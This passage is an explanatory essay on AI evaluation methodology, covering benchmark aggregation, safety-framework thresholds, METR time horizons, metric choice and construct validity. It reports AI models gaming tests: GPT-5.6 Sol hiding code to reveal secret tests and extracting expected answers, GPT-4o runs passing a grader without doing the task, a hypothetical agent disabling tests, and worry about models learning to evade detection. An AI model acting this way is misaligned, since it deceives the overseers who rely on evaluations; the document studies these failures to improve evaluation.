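Despite these problems, a combined score can carry more information than any of its parts. Ho and colleagues tested this with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Their capability estimates, which combine many benchmarks, accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining many benchmarks partly cancels out the quirks of each one.

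An index can also track progress for longer than a single benchmark can, because early models all score near zero on hard tests and later models all score near 100% on easy ones. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Small gaps between models are less reliable. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, but their 90% intervals overlap.

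Changes in the trend are harder to establish than the trend itself. Ho and colleagues estimate that the rate of progress nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 of their original units a year. But on simulated data with no acceleration, their detection method wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that other evidence should then confirm. METR's time horizons also grew faster in 2024, but both measures rely on tests designed with current models in mind, so they may be distorted in the same way.

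The practical argument for a single score is that someone eventually has to make one decision. A manager who receives twenty failure rates and no rule for combining them will still combine them, perhaps by giving most weight to whichever is most alarming or convenient. If the weights are written down, colleagues can object to them and recalculate the score.

The rule can also have more than one step. For the three systems at the start, a developer could set a limit of 2% on the weapons category, which no other result can offset, and then choose the system with the lowest mean among those that meet the limit. Only R meets it, so the developer wouldn't need the mean. If a second system also met the limit, the developer would need the mean, and the assumptions behind it, to choose between them.

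## How do these choices change a safety decision?

A developer that sets a 2% limit on failures in a weapons test does so because of what might happen outside the test, so someone has to show that the test result is connected to those outcomes. Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which state the capabilities that would make them add safeguards or delay a release. These frameworks often describe thresholds in terms of real-world consequences, while most of the evidence consists of task scores.

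OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds without giving numbers. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented new pathways. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on an earlier model, includes numerical evidence. GPT-4o scored 69% on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats when OpenAI took the most common of ten answers. OpenAI rated the biological risk "low" because it judged that the model did not help enough with creating threats to reach "medium", but it did not state what score would have been enough.

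*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually not explaining why their results, which often seem strong, indicate safety. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, locates the problem in the step from a score in a system card to a claim about capability, release or remaining risk.

### Three steps from a task score to harm

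Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking challenges. A developer has to take three steps, each with its own assumptions, to conclude from this that releasing the model would lead to more damaging attacks.

| Step | Main assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| From score to ability | The tasks represent real hacking, and the model did its best | The answers were in the training data, or the harness was poor |
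| From ability to use | Attackers can get the model's help and do better with it than without it | Filters block them, or existing tools work just as well |
| From use to harm | The attacks get past real defences and do damage | Defenders notice the intruder or restore their data from copies |

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. The assumptions they list include that the developer has considered all the important threats, that the test tasks are valid stand-ins for the real ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full capability.

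The first step can go wrong because a poor harness makes a model look weaker than it is, or because a faulty grader makes it look stronger. In OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-4o could act autonomously, a few runs passed the automatic grader although the model had not done the task. In one case, it had set up a web server with the right interface but had not connected it to a language model, which the task required.

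For the second step, evaluators need to observe people, as in an uplift study. OpenAI partly did this with GPT-4o by randomly assigning experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with the help of the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. But the outcome was still written answers, and the later laboratory trial with novices suggests that better answers don't necessarily lead to success in the laboratory.

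The third step depends on facts that no test of the model can supply. Let *N* be the number of people who attempt an attack in a year, *q* the chance that each succeeds and *H* the average harm per success. The extra harm from a release is

*N*₁*q*₁*H*₁ − *N*₀*q*₀*H*₀,

where 1 marks the values with the model and 0 the values without it. Suppose 200 people attempt an attack and 1% succeed, which makes two successful attacks. If the model raises the success rate to 3%, there will be six. If the easier attack also attracts another 100 people, there will be nine. A task score is evidence about *q*₁ only, and weak evidence if defenders use the same model to repair their systems.

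*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, describes one way to connect scores to threats. Irregular plots success against difficulty, much as Zhou and colleagues do, but lets the evaluator choose the success rate that defines the capability level, such as 10% instead of 50%. Suppose a model succeeds on 95%, 80%, 40%, 12% and 2% of tasks at difficulty levels 1 to 5. Its capability level is about 4.2 with a 10% cut-off and about 2.8 with a 50% cut-off.

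Irregular then compares such levels with a threat model, an account of how an attack could happen and what abilities it requires. An attack may have several routes, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one of them. A model that can only write deceptive emails could not attack a large company's network autonomously, but the risk changes greatly if it can also exploit flaws and move between computers. The requirements determine what a given capability level means for safety, but Irregular leaves the method for setting them to future work.

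### Which results should trigger a threshold?

Results on several tests rarely agree, so a developer also needs a rule for combining them. OpenAI's persuasion rating for GPT-4o shows how much the choice of rule can affect the result.

For text, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in 3 of 12 cases. For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. GPT-4o's audio clips changed opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, the measured effects of GPT-4o's clips and conversations were close to zero.

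| Rule | Has GPT-4o crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|
| It beats people in any text comparison | Yes |
| It beats people in most text comparisons | No |
| It beats people on average, in text | No |
| It beats people on average, in voice | No |
| OpenAI's thresholds, set in advance | Marginally in text ("medium"), not in voice ("low") |

OpenAI gave persuasion as a whole a "medium" rating. A good argument for reacting to the strongest result is that someone running a propaganda campaign can choose the format and topics on which the model does best. But OpenAI does not explain what "exceeded" means in its summary of the 12 comparisons, so the strength of this result is hard to judge. If GPT-4o and the writers were equally persuasive, the chance of GPT-4o exceeding them in three or more of 12 independent comparisons would be 98% if "exceeded" means only a higher estimate, but 0.3% if it means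 a lead so clear that chance would produce it in only 2.5% of comparisons.

A rule that any single indicator can trigger becomes more sensitive with every test the developer adds. Suppose each of 12 independent tests has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model and a 30% chance of flagging a dangerous one.

| Flags needed to cross the threshold | Harmless models that cross | Dangerous models that cross |
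|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 12 | 46% | 99% |
| At least 2 of 12 | 12% | 91% |
| At least 3 of 12 | 2% | 75% |

The best row depends on the consequences of each mistake. If crossing the threshold only means another month of testing, a developer can accept many false alarms. If it means cancelling the model, the developer might respond to a single flag by repeating that test with new participants.

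OpenAI's framework at the time also gave a model the same overall risk rating as its highest-risk category. GPT-4o was rated "low" in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, so the borderline persuasion result alone made it "medium" overall. OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Without the persuasion category, the same test results would have made GPT-4o "low" overall.

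No simple rule would have worked for combining GPT-4o's autonomy test results. The model passed 95% of the questions in OpenAI's coding interview when one success in 100 attempts was enough. It solved 19% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and failed all 100 trials of tasks that required it to copy itself and acquire resources. A rule triggered by any high score would have raised an alarm, and an average of such different tests would mean little, so someone had to judge that the failure to copy itself and acquire resources mattered most.

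Expert judgement can take account of the quality of each test, but outsiders find it harder to predict or check. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject their advisers' recommendations, with oversight by a board committee. These leaders also have a commercial interest in the release, which makes it more important that they record their reasons.

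A developer can also act before it has reached a conclusion. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, while it kept testing the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. The company had concluded that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

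"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, which makes sense when a mistake could be severe. The rule works only if the developer states what evidence would rule the capability out, since a finite number of tests cannot completely exclude a rare ability. Precaution also costs money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

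The wording of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity also shortens the argument. The threshold describes what a model can do, so OpenAI can apply it after the first of the three steps. The general definition of Critical, a new pathway to severe harm, still requires the other two steps.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has become a common piece of evidence about the autonomy of AI systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. METR records how often a model completes each task and fits the kind of S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues use, with the length of the task in place of its demands. In simplified form, the curve is

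P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^{−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)}),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works. An agent might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes.

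On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Both figures come from the same curve, and together they imply a β of about 0.41. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
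| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The two horizons are so far apart because the curve is fairly flat. A flat curve also makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in the results, since the success rate differs by only 7 percentage points between a task of nearly five hours and one of eight.

A model with a steeper curve could rank differently at 50% and 80% success. If its 50% horizon were 2 hours and its β were twice that of Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be about 37 minutes. It would then rank below Opus 4.5 at 50% and above it at 80%. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should use the horizon at 80% success or higher. Someone worried about an attacker who can retry and recognise a success might reasonably use the horizon at 50% or lower.

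METR has made safety judgements without relying on a fixed limit for the horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 model, it estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement, and also considered that OpenAI had not changed the model's design or training in ways that would greatly affect the risk.

GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to measure because the estimate depends on how METR (2026) scores its cheating attempts. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer.

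| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which four succeed honestly, four succeed by cheating and two fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. When the curve is flat, differences this large can move the horizon by a factor of ten or more. Discarding cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

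Counting cheating as failure estimates how often Sol delivers legitimate work, which is what an employer would want to know. But it can understate ability, because an agent that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success estimates how often Sol gets past the grader by any means. Discarding the attempts where Sol cheated would estimate honest ability only if those tasks were as hard for Sol to solve honestly as the others, and Sol probably cheats more on hard tasks. Running the tasks again with the loopholes closed would be better than any of these three treatments.

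If a developer had set a limit of 40 hours, about one working week, Sol would be below it under the first treatment and above it under the other two. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

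That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on expert judgement and partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

If the evaluator wants to measure trustworthiness rather than ability, the cheating is the main finding. But a lower rate of cheating doesn't always mean that a model is more trustworthy. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

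### How much AI research is automated?

Fully automated AI research is one of the outcomes safety frameworks are meant to warn of, because AI systems that improve their successors could speed up progress beyond what people can check. In 2026, AI companies published several measures of how close they are to it, and these measures seem at first to contradict each other.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It has also reported a 52-fold speed-up on one programming task, but says it has seen no sustained doubling of its rate of progress attributable to AI.

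In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

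| Measure | Who measured it | Question it answers | What it would support alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of merged code | Anthropic | Who writes the code? | Anthropic's staff now write little of their code by hand |
| 26% of work "led" by Claude | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | Who takes the lead on the work? | Staff delegate much more than they did in February |
| 52-fold speed-up | Anthropic | How well does Claude do on one task with a clear score? | Claude is very good at that kind of task |
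| No sustained doubling | Anthropic | Is research as a whole much faster because of AI? | AI has not yet doubled the pace |
| "Research intern" | OpenAI | Can a system do a well-defined task of a few days? | Researchers can hand over such tasks, with supervision |
| Two case studies | Kirgis and colleagues, with the papers' authors as judges | Would experts accept an agent's answer to an open question? | Agents can do the engineering and still fail at the research |

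Anthropic's largest and smallest figures are compatible because speeding up one part of a project does little for the rest. If a part takes up a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If programming takes 40% of the time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times as fast. If a part takes 5% of the time, even a 52-fold speed-up makes the project only 5% faster. To double the pace, AI has to remove half of the total time, which also includes choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results.

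Limits based on these measures would also be reached at very different times. A limit on the share of code would have been reached long ago, without progress having doubled. A limit based on doubling is much closer to the consequence people worry about, but it would be reached only after progress had already sped up. It also requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. The share of work that Claude leads may be the most useful early warning of these measures, provided that people check a sample of the ratings, since Claude models are in effect rating their own contribution.

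The companies all have an interest in how their own figures look. Kirgis and colleagues provide the most independent evidence, but two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. Their results are also consistent with OpenAI's claim, because a research intern works on tasks that someone else has defined. Even on such tasks, more than half of the successful runs of four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's report on the announcement.

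Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's progress in making models predict text more accurately sped up steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. Here again, an outsider who saw only the faster progress could easily have taken it for evidence of AI improving itself.

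### A shared limit on prediction error

OpenAI published that figure as part of a proposal for a new kind of threshold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that Du and colleagues used to study when abilities appear.

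According to Free Press Journal, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation set, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once its models' log-perplexity fell below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.8 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37% to 45%. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor their models better.

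A perplexity limit would avoid some of the problems with task scores. Developers can measure perplexity during training, before anyone builds a harness, and a model cannot improve its perplexity by exploiting a faulty grader. The limit could also cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

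But perplexity is a less direct measure of harm than any task score, because inferring harm from it requires another step before the other three, from predicting text to performing tasks. Pachocki acknowledges that it would have been hard to foresee which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and notes that it describes the base model, before further training. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while later training or a better harness made the system much more capable.

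Different laboratories' scores are also not directly comparable, an objection that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Microsoft's head of AI. Loss depends on which texts the model predicts and how the developer divides them into fragments, so OpenAI's 0.8 and the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found are on different scales. If every developer used the same unpublished texts and calculated loss per character, much of this problem would disappear.

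A perplexity limit would probably work best as a trigger for more thorough testing, since a developer can apply it early and with little compute. The developer would still need task scores and studies of users to decide whether to release the model. Pachocki has not proposed a value for the first limit or a date for it to take effect.

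## How can an evaluator show that the chosen level is suitable?

A perplexity limit could be good enough for deciding when to test a model more thoroughly but a poor basis for deciding whether to release it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, argues that a score is valid only for a particular interpretation and use. To defend a level of abstraction, evaluators therefore have to state what they will use the result for.

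### Working back from the decision

An evaluator can first write down the decision that depends on the result, the tolerable rate of wrong decisions, and the claim the result has to support. The evaluator can then find the coarsest level that still separates cases calling for different decisions, and test whether it separates them in practice.

Suppose a company wants to merge a coding agent's changes without human review whenever it safely can. It will accept the agent switching off a test in at most 1% of the changes merged this way. In a hypothetical pilot of 1,000 runs, 100 have a failed test, so their changes go to a reviewer in any case. Of the other 900, 60 have a skipped test. Staff read the logs of all 60 and find that the agent switched off the test in 45 runs and a developer had done so months before in the other 15.

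| What the company's check records | Merged without review | Agent had switched off a test | Reviewed needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether any test failed | 900 | 45 (5%) | 0 |
| Tests passed, failed and skipped | 840 | 0 | 15 |
| The same counts, plus tool calls | 855 | 0 | 0 |

Recording only whether a test failed is too coarse, because it groups 45 changes that need review with 855 that don't. Counting skipped tests is enough, because finding no bad merges in 840 puts the upper bound on their rate at about 0.4% by the 3/*n* rule, well below the limit. Recording tool calls as well would save 15 reviews per 1,000 runs, and the company can work out whether that is worth the effort.

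The coarser check is easier to run and explain, and it leaves fewer labels to get wrong. But the company could show that it was sufficient only because staff had checked the finer records during the pilot. The company should keep collecting those records for a sample of runs, because a new version of the agent might weaken a test without skipping it, and so without changing the counts.

### Four kinds of evidence

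The pilot tests the level against one known fault. Evaluators usually need broader evidence too, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, distinguishes several kinds of evidence.

Content evidence shows that the tasks cover the domain of the claim. If all 1,000 runs in the pilot came from websites and the company also plans to use the agent on phone apps, the pilot lacks content evidence for the apps. The company could sample recent requests from its own programmers and check what share resemble a task in the pilot.

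Convergent evidence shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that it agrees less with measures of different constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives an example with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores followed scores on a geography quiz just as closely, they would be evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, and little evidence of mathematical ability specifically.

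Predictive evidence shows that a score forecasts what happens later. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing tests from before a release with monitoring after it. Monitoring might show that a model's code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The developer could then add a test of how readable the code is.

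In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for convergence and discrimination among 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias. For every pair of benchmarks, they calculated how closely their rankings of the models agreed.

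Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, so they lacked convergent evidence. Capability benchmarks for different concepts, by contrast, could agree too strongly. For example, rankings on a reasoning benchmark could agree as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks, so it is doubtful that the two groups measure separate abilities.

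Desai and colleagues also compared answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, they fitted two statistical models. One gives each AI system a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate ability for each. They then checked which model better predicted a held-out fifth of the answers. If the model with separate abilities predicts no better, the answers provide little evidence that the benchmarks measure different things.

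BBQ is a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, but ranking models by their BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks. This matters for safety claims because, as Desai and colleagues report, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that developers publish for a new commercial model. A new model may therefore score better because it reasons better, without being any less biased.

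Benchmarks can also agree because they share a format. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format or scoring method agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. Two multiple-choice tests might agree partly because models that follow answering instructions score higher on both. An evaluator looking for convergent evidence should therefore compare tests that differ in format, such as a multiple-choice test of honesty and a review of what agents report after real tasks.

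When two tests agree only weakly, the evaluator has to check their definitions and individual questions to find out why. Two bias benchmarks, for example, may disagree because one of them is poor or because they define bias in different but equally sensible ways.

### The safetywashing study

The concern that safety benchmarks might really measure capability is older than these results. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested it on models that are now long out of date. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then calculated a single capability score for each model,

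capability = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂,

where each *z* is a rescaled benchmark score and the weights *w* are the ones that make the models differ as much as possible (the first principal component). This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 scores. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with every safety score arranged so that higher meant safer.

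Ren and colleagues found that two popular tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. The tests' correlations with training compute were almost the same. By comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues regard anything below 0.40 as low. They concluded that a company could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in these scores as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing. They found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would have this problem, so they asked designers to publish each safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

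A high correlation with capability weakens some claims more than others. Suppose a company's new model gives harmful answers to 4% of test questions, compared with 8% for its old model. If the test is otherwise sound, users benefit from the improvement whatever caused it. But the company may also claim that its safety research caused the improvement. If other models as capable as the new one typically give harmful answers to 5% of the questions, then greater capability probably explains three of the four percentage points, leaving at most one for the safety research.

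Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. The high correlations may also partly reflect the choice of models, as with Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks. The models ranged from one with half a billion weights to some of the largest open models of the time.

A later paper, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, notes that the 2024 study measured a broad association with capability but did not rerun agents under matched conditions. It also cites a check of 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks, which agreed poorly with each other. This result and the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found suggest that removing the influence of capability would not be enough, because what remained might still differ from one safety benchmark to the next.

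### A statistical model of construct validity

If larger models do better on nearly everything, scores on two benchmarks can correlate just because both rise with model size. Kearns tried to separate size from ability using the OpenLLM Leaderboard's public results for 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from model size.

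Kearns's "structured capabilities model" has two parts:

score on task *i* = *L*ᵢ₁*C*₁ + … + *L*ᵢ₅*C*₅ + error,

*C*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ log(size) + the part that size does not explain.

The five *C*s are underlying capabilities, and each *L* is a loading, a measure of how much a task depends on one of them. Before fitting the model, Kearns transformed the scores to allow for lucky guesses and S-shaped progress. An evaluator can look directly at the loadings for convergent and discriminant evidence, since two tests of the same ability should both load heavily on it and a test of something else should not.

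Kearns compared this model with ordinary factor models, which leave out size. The table shows how much of the tasks' shared variation each version assigns to its largest capabilities. RMSEA measures error, so lower is better.

| Version | Largest capabilities | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line, without size | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| S-shaped, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| S-shaped, with size (Kearns's model) | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

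Earlier researchers found one dominant factor in such data and took it for a general ability. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a proxy for size, because it breaks up in the structured model. However, it breaks up in almost the same way in the S-shaped version without size, so changing the curve's shape seems to explain more of the difference than including size does.

The evidence on fit is also mixed. The S-shaped version without size fits best on the usual absolute measures, while Kearns's model does better on two criteria that weigh fit against complexity. To test prediction, Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the top fifth of scores on the omitted task from capabilities estimated on the others. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. Kearns's model did better than the principal-components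 method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and one task accounts for about 70% of it.

I see the thesis more as a demonstration of a method than as proof that these five capabilities exist. Kearns acknowledges deriving the capabilities from the data instead of testing a theory stated in advance. All the tasks are multiple-choice, and none measures safety. An evaluator can still use the idea of checking how much agreement between two tests remains after accounting for size.

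### Eight rates from the same conversations

An evaluator can use a sensitivity analysis to check whether a release decision would change under another reasonable choice of metric. The analysis repeats the calculation with each choice in turn. Correlations between benchmarks can't show whether the decision would change.

Suppose an evaluator tests a chatbot in 400 conversations of 10 replies each, 100 for each of four hazards. The developer has said it will not release the chatbot if the violation rate exceeds 5%. In this hypothetical example, each conversation with a violation contains exactly one violating reply.

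| Hazard | Conversations | With any violation | With a severe violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Fraud | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Harassment | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 20 | 9 |

The developer did not say whether every violation counts or only severe ones, whether the rate is per reply or per conversation, or whether the limit applies to the mean rate across the four hazards or to the highest. These three choices give eight rates, and the three in bold exceed 5%.

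| What counts | Unit | Mean of the hazards | Worst hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | Reply | 0.8% | 2% |
| Any violation | Conversation | **8%** | **20%** |
| Severe violation | Reply | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Severe violation | Conversation | 3% | **9%** |

The highest rate is 67 times the lowest, so a developer could truthfully report that only 0.3% of replies contained a severe violation, while a critic could say, just as truthfully, that one in five conversations about self-harm went wrong.

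The developer has to choose the unit and the limit together. The unit seems to be the most important choice here only because the limit stays at 5% when the unit changes, and no rate per reply exceeds 5%. With ten replies in a conversation and at most one violation, a limit of 5% of conversations corresponds to 0.5% of replies. Under that limit, the rates of 0.8%, 2% and 0.9% are too high and 0.3% is not, so the verdicts match those per conversation.

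The chatbot passes only on the mean rate of severe violations. If minor violations don't count, the developer only has to decide whether good results on three hazards can make up for a bad result on self-harm. Even the passing result is uncertain, because 12 severe cases in 400 conversations give a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 5.2%.

### Choosing before seeing the results

A developer who calculates all eight rates first can pick the one that permits a release. The developer may do this honestly, because there are good reasons for each version and people are more easily convinced by reasons that suit them. Having more versions to choose from also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If a system were exactly at the limit on four independent measures, each would have about an even chance of coming out below the limit, and at least one would do so about 94% of the time.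 Rates calculated from the same conversations are not independent, so the real figure would be lower.

To keep the results from influencing the choice of metric, the developer can record that choice before the test begins: what counts as a violation, what counts as severe, the unit, the limit, the rule for combining hazards, and how to handle unclear cases. A dated copy held by someone outside the project makes later changes visible. The developer may still calculate other rates, and should publish them, but can't substitute one for the chosen rate after seeing the results.

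Evaluators often need to see some data before they can make a good choice. They can use a small pilot to choose the metric, then base their decision on new conversations. If an unforeseen problem forces a change, such as a judge misreading one language, they can report the result under both the old rule and the new one.

Public leaderboards face the same problem when a company submits many models and publishes only the good results. Kearns cites research showing that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. The OpenLLM Leaderboard tried to discourage this by making the results of every submitted model public and permanent.

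A developer can fix the choice in advance and still choose what favors its model. If its last three models all did badly on self-harm, it already knows that the mean score across hazards will look better than the score on the worst one. Someone without a stake in the release should therefore agree to the choice, or at least have a chance to object.

### Checking one level against another

An evaluator who has records at two levels can use Floridi's consistency condition to check them against each other. If a summary marks a run as "stayed within permissions", the run's log must not contain a forbidden tool call. A program can recalculate the summary from the log for every run and list the mismatches.

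For nested levels, Floridi also requires every value in the summary to have at least one counterpart in the detailed record. Suppose a report allows the grade "refused after warning the user", but the log has no field for warnings. Nobody could derive that grade from such a log, so whoever assigned it must have relied on something else.

Passing these checks is only weak evidence that the level is suitable. Floridi describes the consistency conditions as quite weak in general, and a summary that rules nothing out is consistent with any log. The checks also cover only what occurred during the test. Suppose an evaluator summarises a coding agent as editing the test settings only when a test fails. Every log could fit this summary even if the agent actually edits them when it is short of time, as long as tests failed in exactly the runs with tight deadlines.

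The evaluator has to intervene to tell these explanations apart, for example by making a test fail with no deadline, and by setting a deadline when all the tests pass. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this idea. It treats a high-level account as valid if changing something in the account has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the real system.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than thirty metrics could detect an invalid high-level explanation. They built a benchmark of ten simulated systems for which people already agree on a correct high-level explanation. One system has moving particles at the low level and a gas law at the high level. Others pair the transistors of an old computer chip with its instructions, or the internal states of a small neural network with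 the sorting program it carries out. For each system, they also made invalid versions by damaging the explanation, the system itself or the translation between the two.

They proposed a metric of their own, the causal abstraction error. In simplified form, it is

error = average of *D*(predicted result, observed result),

where the predicted result is what the high-level account expects after a change, the observed result is what the system does after the matching change, translated into high-level terms, and *D* is the distance between them. The average runs over many randomly chosen changes. Some of these affect only parts of the system that the account leaves out. If such a change alters the result, the account has left out something that matters.

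Metrics that only compare outputs or measure matching information inside the system did not reliably separate valid from invalid accounts. In six controlled tests with subtle faults, many of which do not show up under normal operation, only the causal abstraction error detected the faults in all six. Versions of it that never disturbed the omitted parts missed some. In most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid account almost every time.

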